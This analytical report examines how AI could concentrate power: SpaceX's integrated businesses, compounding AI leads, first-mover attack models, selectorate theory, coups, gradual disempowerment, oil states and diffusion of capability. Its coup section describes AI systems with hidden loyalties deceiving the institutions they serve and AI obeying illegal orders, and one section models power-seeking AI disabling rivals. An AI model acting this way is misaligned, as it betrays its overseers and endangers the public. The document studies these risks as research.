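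Part of the benefit is ordinary business efficiency. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, and profits from one business can pay for another. It also sells launches to competitors, and in 2025 it carried out those bought by Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink. This is evidence that SpaceX does not have a policy of shutting rivals out, although a competitor that needs its rockets still has to worry about its place in the launch schedule.

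Joint ownership also removes people who could say no. Suppose a harmful project needs a launcher, a satellite network, a data centre and an AI model, and that any owner would agree to take part with a probability of 0.7. If four owners decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

With a single owner it is 0.7. Real owners don't decide independently, since they may share investors or obey the same government, so the true difference is probably smaller. Employees might also refuse.

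A company that owns several businesses can also use one of them as leverage in a dispute over another. A government that relies on Starlink may hesitate to fine X, even if nobody makes a threat. Each business also gives SpaceX different information about its customers. The operator of a satellite network has to know roughly where its terminals are, and a coding tool processes its users' code. There is no public evidence that SpaceX combines such information to gain power over anyone.

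Putting data centres in orbit would weaken the check that local voters and utilities have on them. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centres. They would not need a grid connection or a town's consent, but they would still need chips, which SpaceX mostly buys from Nvidia. Nobody has yet run AI in orbit on anything like that scale.

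They would also need the commission's approval, which is one of several powers the state keeps over SpaceX. American agencies license its launches and its use of radio frequencies, and other countries decide whether Starlink may operate on their territory. The US government is also one of SpaceX's most important customers, but it depends on the company too. When Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its main contracts.

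Oversight of SpaceX in the Ukrainian dispute has been weak so far. The Pentagon's inspector general refused a request from members of both parties to investigate the Starlink slowdowns in Ukraine (Associated Press, *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026). A leading Democrat in Congress then warned that lawmakers would withhold money for SpaceX's systems unless the administration and Musk disclosed who had ordered the slowdown (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers*, 2026). Congress can make that threat without SpaceX's permission, but carrying it out could deprive the American military of satellite services that it would struggle to replace quickly.

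## How an early lead could grow into lasting dominance

Technological leads usually shrink as rivals copy the leader. A lead in AI might grow instead, if better AI helped its owner pull further ahead. A company can sell access to its models and spend the revenue on compute for better ones. AI can also speed up AI research. It might make one country's economy grow faster than those of other countries, and a larger economy can pay for more military power.

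### What a six-month lead is worth

If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has

$$2^{L/d}$$

times its rival's capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's *time horizon* is the time that skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so a six-month lead is worth a factor of 2<sup>6/3.6</sup>, or about 3.2. If the leader's model has a time horizon of 27 hours, the model of a rival six months behind has one of about 8.5 hours.

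The factor stays at 3.2 as long as both developers improve at this pace. It grows only if the time lead lengthens or progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same six-month lead would produce a factor of 10.

The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so a six-month lead would still give the leader a time horizon about 2.9 to 3.6 times as long as its rival's. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

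However, the length of the tasks AI can complete is not a measure of its power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained with clear criteria for success. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. It also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take people longer to fix.

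Increasing task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 3.2 could therefore be a small advantage or a large one, depending on the starting task length.

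Models also do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked some to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons in the companies' data were 33 and 41 times shorter than the extrapolated ones, and OpenAI's was growing much more slowly. METR's results may still hold for its own tasks, but power depends more on the messy work that companies and governments do. If capability at that work doubled only once a year, a six-month lead would make the leader only about 1.4 times as capable.

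### Revenue that buys compute

Training a leading model costs far more than serving one more customer, so a company's cost per customer falls as it grows. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $20 a year to serve. In the first year, a company with 10 million customers spends $120 on each, while one with 100 million spends $30 and can set a price well below its smaller rival's costs. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that, because of such economies of scale, the market for the most capable models tends towards *natural monopoly*, in which one firm can supply everyone at a lower cost than several could. They also found that a company can save some money by making models for several uses. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

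No company has monopolised frontier AI so far. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. Since then, its revenue has grown by three to four times a year while Anthropic's has grown tenfold, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). The loop in which revenue pays for more compute has therefore worked even better for a follower than for the leader, though this follower had rich backers. Vipra and Korinek noted that Anthropic already had substantial funding from Google's parent company.

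The same loop may still concentrate compute in the leading group. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is

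$$s(t) = 0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The two companies' share of the world's compute would double about every 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln(4/3)). It would reach 40 per cent after 2.4 years, 80 per cent after 4.8 and 100 per cent after about 5.6. It cannot go higher, so before then the companies' growth must slow to the world's rate, or the world must build compute faster. To keep quadrupling their compute, the companies would need investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

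Slower growth in compute would probably slow AI progress, so a lead of a given number of months would be a smaller advantage. But followers might not benefit, because the leaders would already be using most of the compute.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can also use their models to improve the next ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The compute used to train leading models has grown by about 4.5 times a year, better training methods have made it about three times as effective each year, and improvements after training may add another factor of three. Together, these give growth of more than 30 times a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it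 ever has. Progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually close access to the company. Its main finding, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

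How much a lead grows depends on how long only the leader progresses at the faster pace. Suppose task length ordinarily doubles every 3.6 months, and the leader is six months ahead when it starts to progress twice as fast. After a year it has made two years' worth of progress, its lead has grown to 18 months at the ordinary pace, and its advantage in task length has risen from a factor of 3.2 to 2<sup>18/3.6</sup> = 32. If its rival achieves the same speed-up after six months, the lead stops growing at 12 months, a tenfold advantage in task length.

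An *intelligence explosion* would require AI improvements to keep accelerating progress, not just speed it up once. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces better models. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the improvements are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, and the process fades. If each leads to another 1.2 times as large, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

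The link from labour to effort is the most uncertain, because researchers need compute to run experiments, however many ideas they have. Davidson thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out the view that scarce compute would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable", but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

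### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an earlier essay by Davidson, asks whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. If every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could together with robots let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, and the essay represents this with the equation

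$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose one bloc produces 60 per cent of world output and grows at 6 per cent a year, while everyone else together produces 40 per cent and grows at 4 per cent. As both rates rise with output, the larger bloc's share reaches 69 per cent after ten years and 86 per cent after 15. Less than two years later, the equation gives it infinite output, so some physical limit would have to intervene first.

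To turn an early lead into lasting dominance, a bloc needs more than half of world output at the start, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a single economy. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half. Cutting off trade would also be costly at first, since no country can make advanced chips by itself.

One objection that Forethought finds fairly convincing is that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, say, a German manufacturer, and the resulting better robots would be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought thinks the government might do this as part of an alliance against authoritarian states, or after a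 small group had seized power in a coup.

One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so a country well into an intelligence explosion could advance faster than they could spread its technology to rivals. This argument is more convincing for software than for robots and factories, which take time to build and which rivals can buy and take apart.

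A single company would find this much harder. The essay describes one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings. If these could build copies of themselves every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, the essay's original forecast for soon after AGI, the same growth would take nine years, giving rivals plenty of time to develop similar AI. Forethought later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible after an intelligence explosion. It also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

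A country with a larger economy can spend more on its military without devoting a larger share of its income to it. If its output grows tenfold while a rival's stays the same, its military budget can also grow tenfold. Civilian inventions can also have military uses. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that helped European navies threaten countries they could not previously reach.

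### When a lead grows and when it fades

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma of the research organisation RAND models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The follower's imitation and investment tend to close each gap, but a gap in one area can widen the gaps in the others. For example, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

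In a simplified model, the leader starts with equal advantages in quality and use, each of which would shrink by 20 per cent a year by itself. Each unit of one advantage also adds *b* units a year to the other. Both advantages then change at a proportional rate of *b* − 0.2 a year, so they grow if *b* is above 0.2 and fade if it is below.

Sytsma simulated several scenarios in which one of two economies had an advantage for the first six months. When the feedbacks were weak and hardware was scarce, the two economies soon returned to parity. When AI improved itself, the gap grew enormously. Very strong feedback between use and quality produced a gap about as large over 20 years, even though AI in that scenario did not improve itself and was only as productive as a person.

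Nobody has measured that feedback in an economy with AGI, so Sytsma tried strengths from 0 to 1. In the simplified version, any value above 0.2 leads to dominance, so the number of simulations in which the leader wins depends heavily on the range chosen. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In the model, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and little it does will help once self-improving AI is driving the gap. This finding on timing depends less on exact values.

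### When the first stays alone

A leader could disable its rivals before they catch up, instead of outgrowing them. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this for AI systems that seek power for themselves. The same timing would apply to a government or company whose AI obeyed it.

Their basic model has four durations. Takeoff time, *T*, is how long an AI system takes to become able to plan an attack or a defence. Attack time, *A*, and defence time, *D*, are how long it then takes to carry one out. Lag time, *L*, is how much later the second system starts. The first can strike after *T* + *A*, and the second is safe after *L* + *T* + *D*. Takeoff time appears in both and cancels, so the first stays alone if

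$$A < L + D$$

An attack that takes one month succeeds against a follower six months behind the leader, however quickly the follower could build a defence once it reached the leader's current level. A follower that is only one week behind and needs two weeks to build a defence survives, because its defence is ready after three weeks, before the attack is complete.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as random. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, the first system is almost certain to stay alone. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3 days, its chance of staying alone falls to about 0.3 per cent.

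Bostrom also thought the course of the takeoff mattered. Suppose a system needs nine months to reach a phase of very rapid progress, and three more to become *superintelligent*, or far more capable than people. A project with a six-month lead becomes superintelligent three months before its rival even reaches the rapid phase. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model this makes no difference, because an attack's success depends on timing, not relative strength. Bostrom's version seems more realistic for any contest in which the stronger side can overcome a defence.

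Being able to attack does not make it worthwhile. An attacker that weighs outcomes by their probability will attack only if its chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{u_{\text{peace}} - u_{\text{failure}}}{u_{\text{victory}} - u_{\text{failure}}}$$

where each *u* is the value it places on an outcome. If victory is worth 100, peace 60 and failure 0, the attack needs a better than 60 per cent chance. If failure would bring a nuclear war valued at −1,000, it needs more than 1,060 / 1,100, or about 96 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader that can attack to do so unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

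Having several rivals also discourages a leader from attacking, because it must defeat all of them to be the only power left. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all five is only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. A leader that isn't sure it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively consider several powers safer than one, therefore favour making failed attacks more harmful to the attacker and keeping each side unsure whether it is ahead.

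The model draws heavily on cybersecurity, where attackers have the advantage at low levels of investment but defenders may gain it as both sides spend more. It also assumes that the follower starts with no defence, whereas states already have armies and some have nuclear weapons.

### What would make a lead decisive

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a leader would have to turn better models into physical or military power before its rivals caught up or combined against it. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* asserts that superintelligence will provide a decisive economic and military advantage. Whether the leader could gain that advantage in time depends partly on how quickly it could build. By the estimates Sytsma uses, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to deploy and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5. Unless AI greatly shortened the work, a six-month lead would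 end long before a factory started on its first day could open. Cyberattacks need no new factories, so they are a more plausible use of a short lead.

Theft could end a lead in models overnight but not a lead in compute, since a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Imitation takes longer but is harder to prevent. Forethought notes that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing, made it much easier to build similar systems. Followers can also train on a leading model's answers or start from open-weight models, which are not far behind.

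Nuclear weapons are a different kind of obstacle to dominance, because a follower can keep them while falling behind in everything else. Suppose the follower has four missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each before it fires. If the outcomes are independent, the leader has an 81 per cent chance of destroying all four, which leaves a 19 per cent chance that at least one survives to fire. But an arsenal protects a country mainly from conquest. It would be much less useful against a leader that outproduced everyone, then settled disputes by deciding who could buy its technology.

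Followers could also pool their compute and markets or, at much greater risk, attack the leader before it got further ahead. But each would be tempted to make a separate deal with the leader instead. The leader's own partners have reason to hesitate, because they could be excluded later. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together.

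A leader might eventually lose its advantage, since followers could catch up once technology approached its limits. Forethought suggests that space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could keep it even after others had matched its technology.

Researchers who expect slow, broad progress doubt that anyone would get that far. They see AI as similar to earlier general-purpose technologies, in that rivals invest and imitate, and organisations need years to change how they work. The models' weakness at judgement supports this view. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised the models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The doubled pace at Anthropic is evidence against the slowest forecasts, but it concerns AI research, where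 work is much easier to check than in running a factory or an army.

Slow progress would make a sudden seizure of power less likely, because rivals would have time to notice and respond. But one leader could still become dominant gradually. In Sytsma's scenario without self-improving AI, the leader takes 20 years to pull away.

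## What happens when rulers need fewer people

A government or company that pulled far ahead of its rivals would still depend on the people inside it. Its leaders would need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their decisions, and workers to produce something they could tax or sell. Any of these groups could refuse to help.

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new German government under Wolfgang Kapp. Senior civil servants ignored its orders, the central bank refused it money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up within five days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Taxpayers have more often bargained with rulers than refused them outright.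 Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, then had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots.

If AI and robots could do these people's jobs, rulers would need the consent of fewer people. A small group might then seize power suddenly, or citizens might lose their influence slowly without anyone planning it.

### The coalition a ruler has to please

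Selectorate theory explains how a ruler's policies depend on how many supporters the ruler needs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set it out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The *selectorate*, of size *S*, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, of size *W*, is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. Where voters elect a president directly, *S* is the whole electorate and *W* is about half of it. In a military junta, *W* may be a few dozen officers.

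Leaders can reward supporters with *private goods*, such as bribes and contracts, which only the supporters receive. They can also provide *public goods*, such as fair courts, which benefit everyone. In an example that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. As private payments, the same money gives each coalition member $1,000/*W*. Members therefore prefer the public good if

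$$20 > \frac{1000}{W}, \quad \text{or} \quad W > 50$$

Suppose the country has 1,000 people.

| Size of coalition | Private payment to each member | What members prefer | Total benefit to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | Public good | $20,000 |
| 40 | $25 | Private payments | $1,000 |
| 10 | $100 | Private payments | $1,000 |

When the coalition shrinks from 100 to 40, its members gain $5 each, but the other 960 people lose everything they were getting. This can happen even if the leader is no greedier than before. Real governments provide both kinds of goods, so the change would usually be more gradual.

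The size of the selectorate affects how much a leader can keep. A supporter who defects to a challenger may lose out later, because the challenger can choose different supporters once in power. In the theory, the defector's chance of a lasting place is *W*/*S*. Suppose the coalition has ten members and leaders stay in office for ten years. A challenger can offer each member at most $100 in the first year, and would then pay the same yearly amount, *g*, as the present leader. Ignoring interest, members stay loyal if

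$$10g \ge 100 + 9\,\frac{W}{S}\,g$$

If only those ten people have a say, *W*/*S* is 1 and the leader must pay each of them the full $100 a year. If 1,000 people have a say, *W*/*S* is 0.01. The leader then needs to pay each of the ten only about $10, and keeps roughly $900.

AI that could do supporters' jobs would help a leader by reducing the number of supporters needed and making disloyal ones easier to replace. The theory would not apply to a leader who needed nobody, and everyone else would depend on that leader's generosity.

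The theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the theory's main concepts are in autocracies, where formal rules for replacing a leader may not exist or may not matter. Researchers also can't count a dictator's essential supporters directly, so they usually estimate their number, *W*, from a few general features of the regime, such as whether the military runs it.

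### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper identifies three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces could plausibly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. If developers trained the AI to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief but did not specify which comes first, it might carry out an illegal order. Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening. Loyal AI could also help an elected leader remove checks on their power without a military coup. Governments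 have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor rule against opponents.

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else. Unlike a human spy, it could be copied, so many institutions might use the same compromised system. Forethought judged in 2025 that AI systems' deception was still basic and easy to discover. Whether auditors can keep detecting it depends on the quality of their tools and how much access developers give them.

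The third is exclusive access to strong capabilities. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading AI projects, and a few people within a project could reserve its best systems for themselves. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Executives or officials might cite security to extend that period, then use the AI to plan a political strategy or break into military networks. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could convince them that a coup had already succeeded.

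The first factor seems the most plausible, because it requires no secrecy and leaders have an everyday reason to want obedient staff. Exclusive access matters less if rivals have similar systems, although Forethought thinks a serious risk would remain even with several leading companies. History is little help in estimating the probability. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt, largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Forethought thinks safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them started early.

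### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no conspiracy or dominant company. They argue that people influence governments and economies both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and simply because these systems can't work without them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if nobody can vote. South Korea and Taiwan both invested heavily in education under authoritarian governments, and both later became democracies.

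Competition could push companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that has staff check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps human soldiers and administrators may fall behind its neighbours. Having more competitors would not prevent this, and might speed it up. Fifty AI companies of equal size would score only 200 on the HHI, an index of market concentration, but the people whose work they replaced would still lose their bargaining power.

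People might also see little reason to object until it was too late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI does some tasks and people do the rest, then collapse before automation is complete. A government could protect living standards by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people would then rely on the state for money when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

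Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with no human in control, which is a different danger from people using AI to dominate others. Before then, a few owners and officials might control AI that still obeyed them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who were losing their jobs might vote for restrictions or go on strike while those actions still had an effect.

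Drago and Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of oil-rich states. They argue that once AI does most of the work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people. They expect companies to automate the most junior jobs first and then work upwards. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago also discussed obstacles to automation, including *tacit knowledge*, which workers have but nobody has written down.

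Even partial automation could greatly weaken a strike. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue. A strike that stops half of that work costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 90 per cent of all taxes and workers pay the rest, the same strike costs it 5 per cent.

### The comparison with oil states

Oil provides a partial test of the argument, because a small workforce can produce enough of it to finance a government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, explain why this could help a dictator. A free press and freedom of assembly help people do business, but also help them organise a revolt. Suppressing these freedoms costs a ruler much less money if the government is funded by oil rather than taxes.

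They tested this with data on national leaders. For leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP cut the risk of losing office by about half. Extra oil exports of the same value reduced that risk by about 20 per cent, though the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also included foreign aid. For leaders with large coalitions, the extra money made no detectable difference.

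Other researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Oil-rich autocracies might have stayed autocratic without oil, for reasons that a comparison between countries would miss. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo therefore studied how each country changed over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy.

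Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as producers earning over $500 of oil income per person. They attribute the change to governments taking control, in the 1970s, of oil profits that foreign companies had kept.

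A study of countries whose oil production fell also supports their view. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports that, 15 years after a country's oil production peaked, its democracy score was about nine percentage points above the trend. The effect appeared mainly in countries where production peaked after 1980. Geology partly determines when production peaks, but wars and sanctions can also reduce production, so politics may explain some of the result.

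In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner argue that the curse, in which oil wealth hinders democracy, is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil helped some tiny Gulf states survive as separate countries, while similar places without oil became parts of larger ones and so are missing from the comparison. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner found no evidence of a curse. Latin America's oil producers had become democracies, and in some regions oil may have helped new democracies last.

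The evidence therefore better supports the narrower claim that easy revenue can help an existing autocrat stay in power if the government controls it. It does not support a general law that such revenue destroys democracy, which is somewhat reassuring for countries that are already democratic when AI begins to replace workers. Most AI profits now go to companies rather than governments, as most oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that took over AI profits would have more in common with the oil states of later decades.

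But even oil-rich rulers have always needed people. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's production, and the shah fled within months. His army had also become unreliable. AI that could run the oil fields and police the streets would have removed both problems, so the history of oil states may lead us to underestimate how secure a ruler with such AI could become. AI companies currently depend on customers at home with money to spend, which oil exporters mostly do not. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this dependence might not last if AI-run businesses increasingly traded with one another.

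### Who could still refuse

A ruler who no longer needed workers might still need the people who own chips, power stations and networks. These owners could restrain the ruler, and they would be harder to replace than ordinary officials. According to selectorate theory, they would want public goods if there were enough owners. But they might want secure contracts and reliable electricity more than schools. The barons who forced King John of England to accept Magna Carta in 1215 won protections mainly for free men, and many peasants were not free.

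Owners also have a reason to refuse to help with a coup. Forethought notes that the coup's leader could afterwards replace even close allies with AI. No promise of a reward would be credible, because the leader would later be strong enough to break it. This *commitment problem* should discourage allies who think ahead, though some may expect to be the exception. Alastair Smith (2023) found that the direction in which political institutions change depends on whether elites or the masses pose the greater threat to a leader. If AI protected a ruler from popular revolt, elites would become the main threat, and the ruler would have more reason to satisfy them than the public. The owners' need for one another is therefore a better defence against one-person rule than against rule by a small, wealthy group.

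Voters could act before they lose their leverage. They could elect governments that spread ownership of AI companies, which would give people an income that officials could not simply stop paying. They could also strengthen courts and legislatures. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its parliament still decides how to use the oil money.

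This seems a good answer for established democracies, if people recognise the problem in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will, because economic growth could hide the problem and AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Voters would also have to agree on a remedy while many of them were still benefiting from AI. People living under dictatorships can't use this defence.

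AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. They could be more dependable than people, because nobody can bribe them and they have no families to threaten. But many steps towards one-person rule are legal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A leader could also use other AI systems to find arguments that persuade military AI systems to obey.

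Identical systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an army has 100 commanders, each with a 30 per cent chance of refusing to join a coup, and the coup fails if at least 20 refuse. If they decide independently, the coup fails about 99 per cent of the time. If 100 copies of one AI model hold these posts and all respond the same way, it fails only 30 per cent of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. An AI model that refused 99.9 per cent of the time would be safer than the commanders, but its developers would have to test it against orders that nobody had thought of before.

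Training AI to refuse unlawful orders also gives power to whoever decides what is unlawful. Forethought warns that if military AI deferred completely to a court or committee on this question, its members could stage a coup. A supreme court can't do that today, because soldiers would ignore a ruling that gave the judges control of the government.

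## How far AI capability spreads to rivals

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers or officials might still face rivals with AI of their own. The quality of that AI depends on the *capability lag*, the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. On most tests the lag is now less than a year and often only a few months, which makes a lasting monopoly on good models unlikely. But a follower whose models are as good as the leader's may still have far fewer chips to run them on.

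### How capability gets out

Capability spreads by at least six routes, and none of them gives a follower everything it needs.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | An idea, and evidence that it works | Data, engineering details and compute |
| Staff who move | Experience, including of what failed | The old employer's code, data and compute |
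| Open-weight models | A working model to run and modify | Usually the data and methods to build the next one |
| Distillation (training on a rival's answers) | Much of the rival's skill | Abilities that the answers don't reveal |
| Theft | Possibly the whole model | People who know how to improve it, and compute |
| Falling costs | Older capabilities at a low price | The newest capabilities |

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge of failed experiments, which published papers usually leave out. Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. By 2023 all eight authors had left Google, mostly to found their own companies.

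Theft or a leak can pass on a whole model at once. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the trained parameters, or *weights*, of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Distillation is slower and requires access to the original model. A developer can prevent it by keeping the model to itself, but then it can't sell access.

Of these routes, open weights give rivals the most, but they are not the same as open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. If the companies that make these models stopped releasing them, users could keep and adjust the ones they had but would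 struggle to build successors.

### Three months, or nine

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first public closed model to score at least as well on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

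In Raschka's figures, the gap has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best of them in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been available since August, so its lag at release was only four or five months.

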